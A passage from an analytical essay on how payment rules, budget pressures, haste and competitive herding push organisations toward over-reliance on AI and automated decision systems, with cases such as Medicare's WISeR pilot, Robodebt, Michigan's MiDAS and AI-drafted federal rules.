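Genzeon took "full responsibility" for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, but said these had not affected its clinical reviews. The released records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer, although OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that Virtix acknowledged procedural problems. CMS later made Virtix submit a plan to correct its missed deadlines, according to law firm Parker Poe's alert *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

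The approval rates are hard to compare. Innovaccer's 80% comes from a presentation to the Ohio State Medical Association (2026), which also gives a dismissal rate of about 22%. The two add up to more than 100%, so the 80% probably leaves out dismissed requests. The Texas figures may or may not leave them out too.

Critics also compare the Texas figures with a 92% approval rate in private Medicare Advantage plans, a number the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) repeats from EFF's legal complaint. But those plans require approval for many kinds of care, whereas CMS picked the WISeR treatments because it thought doctors overused them. If CMS chose well, the approval rate under WISeR should be lower.

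Vendors can also refuse a request because it has technical errors or insufficient records, even if no reviewer thought the treatment unnecessary. Doctors who had never needed approval before probably made many such mistakes in the first months. The vendor can still earn its payment if the doctor never corrects the request.

### Launch trouble or the payment rule?

Most of the problems in the letters seem to come from a rushed start. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would have to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. EFF quotes Innovaccer as saying that "auto-affirming is the only path available". Innovaccer earned nothing from those approvals, so the payment rule can't explain them.

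The rule also doesn't reward delay directly. A vendor gets no money for a request it hasn't answered, and late answers lower its quality score. Office of Senator Cantwell (2026) told the health secretary in a letter that the pilot "financially rewards contractors for delaying or denying care". The claim about denials follows from the formula, but the claim about delay is harder to support.

However, payment is indirectly connected to the delays. Vendors pay for all the reviewing and earn nothing from approvals, so hiring more people to clear a queue of mostly valid requests costs them money and brings in very little. A fee for each review would at least cover those wages. Poor planning can explain a backlog in February, but this incentive would become a more likely cause if long waits continued after the software was working.

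Some of the burden would exist under any payment rule. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had driven two and a half hours every three months for years to get a spinal injection. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that he made the trip in February, learned that he needed approval, and had to return for the injection. When the clinic wanted him back to fill in a form about how he felt, he didn't go. If he gives up before anyone files another request, Medicare saves money but the vendor earns nothing.

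High refusal rates are the hardest to interpret. In a survey of Washington hospitals, respondents complained of denials that were often inconsistent with clinical criteria and gave no clear reasons, according to a report from the Office of Senator Cantwell. That pattern could come from a vendor trying to refuse as much as possible, untested software, or new reviewers who misread the rules. The hospitals also have a financial interest, since they lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure.

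Comparing expensive and cheap treatments could provide better evidence. The vendor's payment rises in proportion to the treatment's cost, but the coverage rules don't change with cost. Independent reviewers could judge a sample of requests. If they found that vendors had refused valid requests for expensive treatments more often than equally well documented, valid requests for cheap ones, the payment rule would be the likely explanation. If vendors had refused both equally often, bad software or confused staff would be a better explanation. It would also help to know whether Virtix's refusal rate fell as its paperwork improved.

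### The opposite incentive

CMS designed WISeR to counter an existing incentive in traditional Medicare, a fee-for-service programme that pays doctors and hospitals for each treatment they provide. A doctor earns the same fee for an injection whether or not it helps the patient. The patient often can't tell in advance whether it will help, and Medicare pays most of the bill.

CMS's notice announcing the pilot, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (Federal Register, 2025), cited an estimate that waste makes up 25% of American health spending. Medicare alone spent about $1 trillion in 2023. Its usual checks catch little of the waste in advance because its regional contractors review only a small percentage of bills before payment, according to a passage in the Congressional Record that congress.wiki (2026) reproduces.

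Overtreatment strains the budget and also harms patients, who risk side effects from injections and operations that don't help them. If the vendors mostly refuse such treatments, reliance on their software could improve care even though the vendors profit from it.

Setting one biased party against another doesn't by itself produce accurate decisions, though. In court, neither of the two interested sides decides the case, but in WISeR the vendor does. Hanson reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to the companies. CMS pays its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they gain nothing from a refusal.

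The doctor's own interest doesn't reliably protect the patient either, because whether she contests a refusal depends on her fee as well as on whether the refusal was wrong. She will fight a wrongful refusal if her fee is worth more than the hours the dispute takes, and she has the same reason to fight a correct one.

### Fewer procedures

Treatment rates did fall. Neprash and Barnett published the first careful estimate, *Changes in Service Use Following the Introduction of AI-Enabled Prior Authorization in Medicare*, in *JAMA* in October 2026. They used a large database of electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with other states over the pilot's first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026) summarises the results in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*.

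| Type of service | Change in pilot states | Change in other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections in the spine | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% |
| Services CMS planned to include but didn't | −2% | +5% |

Relative to other states, injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%. The raw percentages in the table imply an 18% fall for injections, so the 15% estimate presumably includes some statistical adjustment. Similar services outside the pilot, shown in the last row, did not change significantly. They should have fallen too if doctors in the pilot states had been cutting back for some unrelated reason.

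The data include patients who weren't in Medicare, so the effect on those who needed approval was probably larger. If half of the injections went to patients in traditional Medicare (an assumed share) and the pilot affected nobody else, an overall fall of 15% would mean a fall of 30% among those patients.

Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the missing procedures would have been wasteful, because they counted only treatments, and avoiding a useless injection lowers the count as much as being denied a useful one. A perfectly accurate reviewer and one who refused requests at random could produce the same 15%. To tell them apart, researchers would have to examine the records of patients who went without treatment, or follow those patients to see whether they ended up in more pain, in hospital or on stronger drugs.

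We also can't tell from a fall in procedures how many the vendors refused. Some doctors probably stopped requesting treatments they expected the vendors to refuse, and others may have sent patients elsewhere or waited for the backlog to clear. The effect faded between the first quarter and the second, which could be because some procedures were only delayed. In Washington, hospitals said that procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight. The effect may also have faded because doctors learned what the vendors wanted to see in a request, in which case they could have been keeping better records or just wording their requests better.

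The study also can't separate the effects of the AI, the payment rule, and the approval requirement, because all six states got all three. Ordinary prior authorization, with salaried reviewers and no software, might have reduced treatment just as much. The results are good evidence that WISeR changed what doctors did, but it is still unknown whether it made care better or worse.

### The fight in Congress

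Democrats have led the opposition to the pilot. In June 2026 they pressed CMS for more data on it (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). Senator Ron Wyden proposed a resolution that would have ended WISeR, but in July senators split by party and refused, by 50 votes to 46, to consider it.

Opposition in the House was less partisan. In June the Republican-led Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. According to Hanson, the law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, so the pilot could end well before 2031.

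It could also grow. CMS has said that it may add companies, regions and services. A June 2025 planning document that EFF released lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possibilities, and mentions services that would need approval "on a more urgent or emergent basis". The existing protections rely on doctors having time to resubmit a request. There is usually time for that with a back problem that worsens slowly, but a patient with a fast-growing tumour may not be able to wait.

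### When a drug maker bought the prompt

In an earlier case, an outside company paid for advice that encouraged more treatment. For years, the American company Practice Fusion gave doctors free medical records software that also displayed prompts about patients' care, and it earned money from advertising. In January 2020, the US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations into payments it had taken from drug makers to influence those prompts.

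In the most serious case, Practice Fusion admitted taking nearly $1 million from an opioid maker for a prompt about pain that was meant to increase prescriptions of long-acting opioids. The drug maker's marketing staff helped design the prompt, which appeared in consultations from 2016 to 2019, during an epidemic of opioid addiction. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, later pleaded guilty to charges that covered the payments. According to the Justice Department, drug makers that paid for prompts could help choose the medical guidelines behind a prompt, the patients who would trigger it and sometimes its wording.

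The software followed simple rules, unlike modern AI, but the same approach would work with a more capable system. The doctors weren't paid to follow the prompt and could ignore it without penalty. Those who followed it presumably mistook it for neutral medical guidance, which is how the drug maker's incentive affected patients' treatment. Telling doctors that the drug maker had paid for the prompt would have removed much of its influence. In WISeR, by contrast, the payment rule is already public, and the vendor earns its $225 whether or not its clinicians know about the rule.

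## Budgets, speed and national competition in government

Unlike a vendor in the Medicare pilot, a minister earns no fee when an automated system refuses a claim, but can still benefit politically from adopting one. Politicians can count the expected savings in a budget before the system has saved anything, take credit for introducing AI quickly, or promise to stay ahead of a rival state. The officials below them then have to meet forecasts, deadlines and usage figures based on these promises. An official who doubts the system has to explain why the government will miss a target that someone more senior has already announced.

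### Savings that a budget has already counted

In 2015 the Australian government set out to recover what it believed were overpayments made to welfare recipients since the 2010–11 financial year. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, the Department of Human Services developed the proposal and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. A pilot began the same year, and later budgets expanded it.

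The scheme, now known as Robodebt, relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread a person's income evenly over the financial year and compared the average with what they had reported while receiving benefits. If the average was higher, the person appeared to owe money.

In an invented example, a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging assigns her $1,000 for every fortnight of the year, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the calculation produces a debt of $6,500 that she doesn't owe.

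The Royal Commission concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. A 2019 ruling found the scheme unlawful, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

Many people had objected long before then. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about averaging in 2017. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* quotes his reaction at the time: "they can't possibly have done that". Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points to several inquiries by oversight agencies and many tribunal decisions against averaging. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by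 Australia's banking regulator, says the scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Yet the government kept raising debts based solely on averaging until November 2019.

The warnings failed partly because a tribunal decision cancelled one person's debt and left the scheme running for everybody else, and partly because officials hid the problem. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the preface by Catherine Holmes, the judge who led the Royal Commission. She described "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light, and remarked on how far public servants would go to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, NACC (2026), later investigated whether people involved had acted corruptly, looking at events that included the original Cabinet approval and an inquiry in early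 2017 by the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government.

The budget helps to explain why officials had so little to gain by speaking up. Suppose it still includes $1 billion in expected savings from a scheme like this. An official who gets the scheme stopped leaves the minister $1 billion short, and the minister then has to raise taxes, cut something else or admit to a larger deficit. Nobody is likely to thank the official for preventing false debts. Until somebody overturns it, a false debt adds as much to the savings as a real one, so the scheme would look more successful if its calculation became less accurate and produced more false debts. By the test for a structural risk, rewarding errors in this way is worse than ignoring accuracy.

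Holmes's findings fit this explanation, but savings may not have been the only motive. Ministers may also have wanted to look tough on welfare cheats, and officials who had defended the scheme had reputations to protect.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In Michigan, the first public criticism was about missed fraud. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reports that the state's Auditor General blamed the unemployment office for failing to catch overpayments and fraud during the recession, at an estimated cost of $260 million. In 2013 the state switched on a $47 million computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which accused people of fraud. The audit had shown the public that missed fraud was expensive, while no comparable figure existed for false accusations, though the audit may not have been the reason the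 state bought the system.

According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, MiDAS ran for nearly two years without active human oversight. Records that the *Detroit Free Press* obtained point to a data import fault that often caused the system to accuse people without all the information it needed.

The error rate depends on the cases counted. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) summarises the state auditor's findings on appeals. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) describes a check of some of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS flagged between late 2013 and mid-2015. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives figures for a later group.

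| Fraud findings examined | Share wrong or reversed |
|---|---|
| Findings that people appealed | 92% |
| State review of some of the 53,633 cases | 93% |
| About 28,000 cases in a later review, with the work unfinished | 47.5% of those reviewed in 2017 |

If the two reviews covered all 53,633 cases without overlap, and the lower rate held for the rest of the second group, about 70% of the findings were wrong. That is below the 93% in the headlines, but it still means that most of the people the state accused of fraud had not committed it.

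Many victims never had a fair chance to report the errors. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given people proper notice of the accusations, so they couldn't appeal in time. A manager who saw few appeals could easily have concluded that the system was working. By December 2016, when Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, called for a review of every automated finding, the state had already identified thousands of mistakes.

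Bridge Michigan reports that the state agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017 and later awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, which the outlet describes as designed to operate without human oversight. Managers made a single decision to rely on MiDAS, when they chose to run it without reviewers. For the nearly two years it ran that way, officials could not accept or reject its output as they could with advice.

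Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS used AI in the modern sense, and Robodebt's central error was simple arithmetic. A modern system could read payslips and notice that someone had changed jobs, and it might make far fewer mistakes. But governments would still have an incentive to protect savings they had already announced, and would still tend to count wrongful debts or fraud findings as successes. Mistakes by modern AI could also be harder to expose. Whiteford could recognise the flaw in averaging from a description of the method, but finding a pattern of errors in a language model's decisions usually requires checking a large sample of cases.

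### Credit for moving fast

An agency can also face pressure to use AI when no particular saving depends on it. In April 2025, the White House's budget office told federal agencies to expand their use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, and the administration's AI Action Plan followed in July. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, argues that these directives put speed and innovation first. Her organisation, Public Citizen, opposes using AI to write federal rules. The memorandum also lists governance and public trust among its aims. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the last three administrations all made AI adoption a priority and that adoption has accelerated in recent years.

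The Department of Transportation's use of AI now extends to drafting safety rules. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. The report drew on internal records and interviews with six staff members. The department's rules cover matters such as keeping aircraft in the air and stopping gas pipelines from exploding.

Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a meeting that President Trump was "very excited about this initiative" and called the department the "point of the spear". According to notes of the meeting, he also said, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ." He wanted "good enough", and added, "We're flooding the zone." He aimed to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days, although writing and revising a complex rule can take months or even years.

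At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. If a rule normally took six months and Gemini did its share almost instantly, staff would need 18 to 36 days for the rest. The 30-day goal therefore roughly fits the presenter's claim, if staff spend no extra time checking Gemini's part. For a rule that normally took a year, the remaining work alone would take more than 30 days.

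Gemini's drafts seem to need checking. When the presenter gave it a topic from the audience, it produced something like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the actual text of the regulation was missing. The presenter was not very concerned about false statements in such drafts because he or she expected staff to catch them. One employee took this to mean that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product". The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return to office, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to do the proofreading.

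If Gemini's drafts got worse, a rule writer in this position would need more time to fix them, but the 30-day goal would stay the same. Taking longer would also embarrass a general counsel who had told colleagues that the president was watching. Two senior technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted that the department was leading a wider effort. One said the claim came from agencies wanting to look like leaders in adopting AI and called it "very much a marketing thing". If he is right, much of the reward comes from announcing the plan, whatever happens to the rules.

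The department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment. Its AI policy (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026) is dated 26 August but has a placeholder for its effective date. The policy is more cautious than Zerzan's remarks and requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results that go into a final action document. This is a safeguard, but it may not cover proposed rules, which aren't final. The policy also doesn't say how much time the reviewer should have.

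Under the same policy, the department automatically deletes AI prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff have to move anything that counts as an official record into a separate system before then. If they don't treat early drafts as records, nobody will be able to compare the published rule with what Gemini wrote. That comparison would be the simplest way to find out how often the proofreaders changed anything.

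Other agencies have similar tools. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions one at the Treasury that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the documents. Governing for Impact, a legal policy group, worries that AI could one day choose what to regulate, write the justification and rebut the public's comments, with only "the most cursory human review".

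Haste can also change what officials ask an AI to do. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) describes how staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, used ChatGPT to assess humanities grants in 2025. They asked whether each grant fell under the diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate, and told ChatGPT to answer in fewer than 120 characters, or about 20 words. That limit left almost no room for reasons that anybody could check.

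### What restrains a hurried agency

A company that replaces good workers with bad AI may lose customers. Ben Zipperer, an economist quoted in Government Executive, points out that government has "no profitability check". A person who depends on unemployment benefits can't take her claim to a competing state agency. Zipperer probably overstates how well this check works on companies, since a patient can't easily change insurers during an illness, but the contrast is fair for most ordinary products.

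Courts provide a different check. American agencies have to show a reasonable connection between the evidence and their decision, and a judge can strike down a rule that lacks one. Lauren McFerran, who heads a technology institute at the AFL-CIO trade union federation, argues that too much reliance on AI could therefore bring more scrutiny from judges instead of more repealed rules. An official who wants the rules to last thus has a good reason to check them. But a lawsuit may take years, while the official can announce the number of finished drafts next month and may have left by the time a judge rules.

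Elected politicians can ask questions sooner. The U.S. Department of Transportation also has an AI tool called SMART, which draws on 200 streams of data to recommend how to manage airspace and schedule flights. The title of its press release, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, gives Duffy the credit. Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia, was sceptical about the tool's introduction at airports around Washington. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reports that a conversation with the head of the Federal Aviation Administration eased some of his worries. Questions like Beyer's force an agency to prepare a defence, but published test results would be a stronger check than a private conversation because they would let other people judge the tool too.

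### Fear of falling behind a rival

In defence, the argument for speed is that a slow country may lose a war. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy memo to its senior leaders and commanders. The memo describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells recipients to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". It doesn't define alignment here, which could mean that AI systems do what their users intend, or just that the department's offices agree with one another.

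Several of the orders change what officials stand to lose by being careful.

| Order in the strategy | Likely effect on the official |
|---|---|
| Eliminate "blockers", including those in testing, evaluation and certification | A tester who asks for another month may look like an obstacle |
| A monthly board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute | A manager can appeal against an internal safety rule instead of meeting it |
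| Be able to deploy new AI models within 30 days of public release | A 45-day test can't finish in time unless it starts before release |
| Justify within seven days any refusal of the AI office's requests for data | Refusing takes paperwork that agreeing doesn't |
| Review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI | A commander who trains without AI may lose money |

The rule on data requests resembles the paperwork rule for Britain's immigration enforcement tool. The strategy also makes future funding of AI projects depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". Judging mission impact means finding out whether a plan made with AI was better than the one officers would otherwise have made, which is hard to do in peacetime. Usage is easy to count every day, so managers will probably give it more weight, even though heavy use of a tool doesn't show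 that its advice is good.

These incentives apply to tools that advise on the use of force. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). The department wanted a first demonstration of each project within six months. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* describes a team set up to advance such work, from which Pete Hegseth, the secretary, mainly expected speed.

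The strategy includes some checks on quality. It calls for continuous field experiments, feedback from operators within days and criteria for "robust experimentation". Laws on testing still apply, because the new board can waive only requirements that aren't in a statute. The department may also be right about the balance of risks for some tools. If an office paperwork assistant makes a mistake, someone can usually correct it, and holding back a better version for a year would waste a lot of time. But the memo states the same balance of risks for tools that recommend targets, where a mistake could kill civilians or widen a conflict.

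Fears about a rival's AI are also hard to disprove. Ministers can eventually compare a budget forecast with actual revenue, but a general can't easily check how good another country's secret AI is. If her own AI's advice got worse, she might reasonably conclude that her country was falling behind and needed to deploy the next version even faster.

The strategy is good evidence of what the department's leaders want, but it doesn't show how commanders treat AI recommendations. Researchers could test this by inserting known errors into recommendations during exercises. If officers caught fewer errors in units where funding depended on usage than in similar units where it didn't, tying funding to usage would be a likely cause.

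### The case that governments adopt too slowly

By contrast, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research, thinks the department has historically used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. Many people say the same about government in general, and they too blame incentives.

An official who approves a tool that wrongly cuts off a family's benefits may face a lawyer, a journalist and a legislative committee. If she spends another year studying it, she will probably face none of them, even if the tool would have shortened the wait for thousands of other families. Those families can't know that they are still waiting because of her delay. She bears much of the blame for a failed adoption and almost none of the harm from a late one, so it is in her interest to wait. Even an official who wants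 to move quickly has to get several levels of approval, go through procurement and train staff.

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the resulting delay is dangerous. She warns that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector in adopting AI and that the gap will grow as AI improves. She thinks a government that can't keep up would be unable to respond to the gravest threats from AI, and its democratic institutions could lose legitimacy. The essay came out two days before the White House's April memorandum.

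Skerry's memo contains a small example of what this might look like, although she draws a different lesson from it. Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. An agency that reads comments by hand would struggle to tell which of 20,000 objections come from real residents. Skerry accepts that agencies need technology to identify fake comments, but she doesn't want AI to write the rules.

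Waiting may also lead to worse adoption later. One danger Vaintrob considers is that a government neglects AI for years and then rushes to install it after a crisis. Its staff would have little experience of where the tools go wrong, and they would be learning under deadlines that discourage checking. On this view, one reason to adopt AI steadily now is to protect against over-reliance.

This seems to be the best part of the argument. Robodebt was also rushed, and a few years of careful trials might have exposed the flaws in income averaging before it reached hundreds of thousands of people. But early adoption only helps if officials use the time to learn and can still say no. A reader responding to *The AI Adoption Gap* on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted a fuller discussion of the downsides, beginning with the government's growing dependence on AI. Political incentives are also a problem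 for Vaintrob's proposal, because a minister who hears that adoption is urgent may skip the careful trials and announce a deadline.

The two diagnoses can both be right, because agencies differ. Brookings found that AI use is still concentrated in a handful of large agencies and that clear bottlenecks remain. The Department of Transportation may be moving too fast on safety rules while a small agency with no AI specialists leaves people waiting for months. A single agency can also make both mistakes if it rushes out a tool that brings its leaders publicity and neglects a duller one that would do more good.

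### Finding out which problem an agency has

For any particular agency, the most useful evidence would be a trial that randomly assigns cases to staff with or without the tool. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a month. Staff alone get 8% wrong and take six weeks, while staff with the tool get 5% wrong and take two. Each month without the tool means 300 more wrong decisions and four extra weeks of waiting for every claimant, so an agency that still won't adopt it is too cautious. But if staff with the tool get 12% wrong and the agency keeps it because the budget depends on it, the agency is over-reliant.

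Independent reviewers would need to judge the decisions without knowing which group made them. They would also have to count both false accusations and missed cases, since a system that accuses nearly everybody of fraud will miss very little of it. During the trial, staff should work under the caseloads and targets they will have afterward.

How an agency responds to bad news is nearly as informative. An agency that pauses a tool when its error rate doubles has some reason to care about accuracy, whatever its leaders have promised. Robodebt had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but Australia's government took almost three more years to stop relying on averaging alone. An agency that rejects a tool after a fair trial may simply have good judgement, but if it never ran a trial, fear of blame is a more likely reason.

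## How adoption by others raises the pressure to adopt

Hospital managers who have doubts about an AI tool may still buy it once a nearby hospital has it. Without the tool, their hospital could lose patients. They may also assume that the other hospital tested the tool and liked the results. And if the tool fails, they will find it easier to defend a purchase that many other hospitals also made.

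These pressures need different remedies. A published trial showing that the tool doesn't work would correct the managers' guess about what the other hospital knew, but it wouldn't bring back patients who never heard of it. All three pressures affect the decision to buy the tool, before anyone has a recommendation to follow or override. They matter for over-reliance because an organisation that buys a tool to keep up with others may install it before finding out how often it is wrong.

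### Losing business to a rival

Suppose two hospitals, Eastside and Westside, each earn 10 a year (all figures are invented). A vendor offers them an under-tested tool that reads scans. It costs a hospital 2 overall, because the licence and the claims over missed cancers cost more than the time saved is worth. But if only one hospital can advertise AI-assisted scans, it takes patients worth 4 from the other. Each cell gives Westside's earnings, then Eastside's.

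| | Eastside doesn't buy | Eastside buys |
|---|---|---|
| Westside doesn't buy | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| Westside buys | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

Westside earns more by buying, whether Eastside buys (8 instead of 6) or not (12 instead of 10), and the same is true for Eastside. So both buy and earn 8 each, although both would have preferred the 10 they had before. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result holds only if the business a hospital can take from its rival is worth more than the tool's net cost. If the advertisement attracted patients worth only 1, neither hospital would buy the tool. The assumption is plausible when patients can see the advertisement but not the error rate. If they could see both, the tool might drive them away.

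If the tool got worse and its net cost rose from 2 to 3, both hospitals would still buy it, so this incentive largely fails the test for a structural risk. They would stop only when the cost passed 4. The table also leaves out any harm to patients that the hospitals don't pay for. Competition does no such damage when the tool is good. If the tool saved each hospital 2, both would end up with 12, and competition would just lead them to adopt it sooner.

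*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds the same structure in decisions to replace workers. In its model, workers dismissed when a firm automates buy less, but the lost sales are spread over all firms. Suppose automating a task saves a firm 3 and costs all firms together 10 in sales. With five firms, each bears only 2 of the loss it causes, so all five automate, and each ends up 7 worse off per task. With three firms, each would bear more than 3 of the loss it causes, so none would automate. According to the paper, talking doesn't help, because each firm still gains by automating even if all of them agree that restraint would raise profits.

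### Guessing that others know something

A hospital can also copy others because their purchases look like evidence that a tool is good. Suppose a new tool is equally likely to be good or bad, and each hospital runs its own test, which is right 70% of the time. The hospitals decide one after another, and each can see which earlier hospitals bought the tool but not their test results.

If the first two hospitals get favourable results, both buy the tool. If the third then gets an unfavourable result, it still buys, because two favourable results and one unfavourable one leave a 70% chance that the tool is good. The fourth hospital knows that the third would have bought either way, so it learns nothing from that purchase and faces the same choice as the third. The same is true of every later hospital, so they all buy whatever their own tests show.

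Ten favourable tests would make it almost certain that the tool was good. Ten purchases made in this way rest on only two tests, which make it 84% likely. A bad tool has a 9% chance of passing both tests and being adopted by everyone, and a good tool has the same chance of failing both and being adopted by no one.

*Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) calls this statistical herding and credits it to economists writing in 1992. Nobody in the example is foolish or biased, and each hospital makes the best use of what it can see. The useful information in the later tests is lost because nobody publishes the results.

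### Failing in company

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models this idea with managers who copy one another and ignore what they privately know. Copying is bad for society but rational for managers who care about their reputation in the job market.

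In the model, some managers are able and others aren't, and nobody knows who is which, including the managers themselves. Only an able manager's private impression of an investment contains information about it. Able managers also tend to make the same mistakes, since they respond to the same evidence. When the investment is an AI tool, that evidence might be a persuasive trial that later turns out to be flawed.

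The table gives an example with invented numbers. Half of managers are able. For simplicity, all able managers get the same impression of a tool, which is right 80% of the time, while each of the others gets an impression as random as a coin toss. The tool is equally likely to be good or bad. One manager has already bought it, and a colleague at another hospital, whose impression is unfavourable, must decide whether to buy it too. The figures show the probability her board will assign to her being able if it assumes that both managers acted on their impressions.

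| Her choice | Tool turns out good | Tool turns out bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy as well | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Decline | 13% | 53% | 33% |

A wrong decision ruins a manager's reputation if she made it alone, but does little harm if another manager made the same one. If she declines a tool that the other manager bought and it turns out bad, she gets little credit for being right, because their disagreement shows only that at least one of them isn't able. She therefore buys the tool despite her doubts. Once the board realises that managers in her position always copy, it learns nothing from her purchase and keeps its estimate of the chance that she is able at 50%. That is still better for her than the 33% she can expect if she declines.

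Scharfstein and Stein believed that this happens only if able managers make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this condition is needed only in a special case. If able managers formed their impressions independently in the example above, the doubtful manager would be exactly undecided. But if the tool had a 60% chance of being good to begin with, she would copy. Her colleague's purchase is evidence that the tool is good, so buying is more likely to make her look right than not buying. In practice, then, concern for reputation and inference from others' choices are hard to separate.

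The model's managers care only about how able they look. A real chief medical officer also cares about patients, which should make her more willing to decline to adopt. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which well-regarded decision-makers copy others less, because they are more confident in their own information and a bad outcome harms them less. If that is right, imitation should be strongest among new managers and at less prestigious institutions.

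### A small difference in who goes first

Organisations differ in how many others must adopt before they do. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the costs for that person. Any mixture of the three pressures can determine the threshold.

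An organisation's threshold is the number of others that must adopt a tool before it will. If ten organisations have thresholds from 0 to 9, one at each number, all ten adopt. The organisation with a threshold of 0 adopts first, which is enough for the one with a threshold of 1. Those two are enough for the one with a threshold of 2, and so on. If the second organisation's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first would adopt, because all the others would need at least two adopters.

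| Thresholds | Average threshold | Final number of adopters |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 1 for all ten | 1.0 | 0 |

The last row adapts an example from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020). Its ten organisations are by far the keenest to adopt of any group in the table, yet none does because each is waiting for someone else to start.

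Granovetter's own example was a crowd of 100 people who might riot. He imagined newspapers describing one crowd as radicals and an almost identical one as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, and he warned against inferring people's dispositions from what a group does. Inferring a tool's quality from its number of users is just as risky. The tool could be identical in all three rows, and even in the first row, where everyone adopts it, only one organisation would have bought it if nobody else had.

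Adoption is still some evidence of a tool's quality, since a better tool should lower thresholds. Real outcomes are also less fragile than the table suggests. Macy and Evtushenko let people occasionally act at random, and found that a little randomness makes cascades more predictable. Under one of their noise settings, each organisation in the second row with a threshold of 2 has about a 12% chance per round of adopting before its threshold is met. Once one does, perhaps because a manager liked the vendor's demonstration, the rest can follow. These chance adoptions help stalled tools spread, whether the tools are good or bad.

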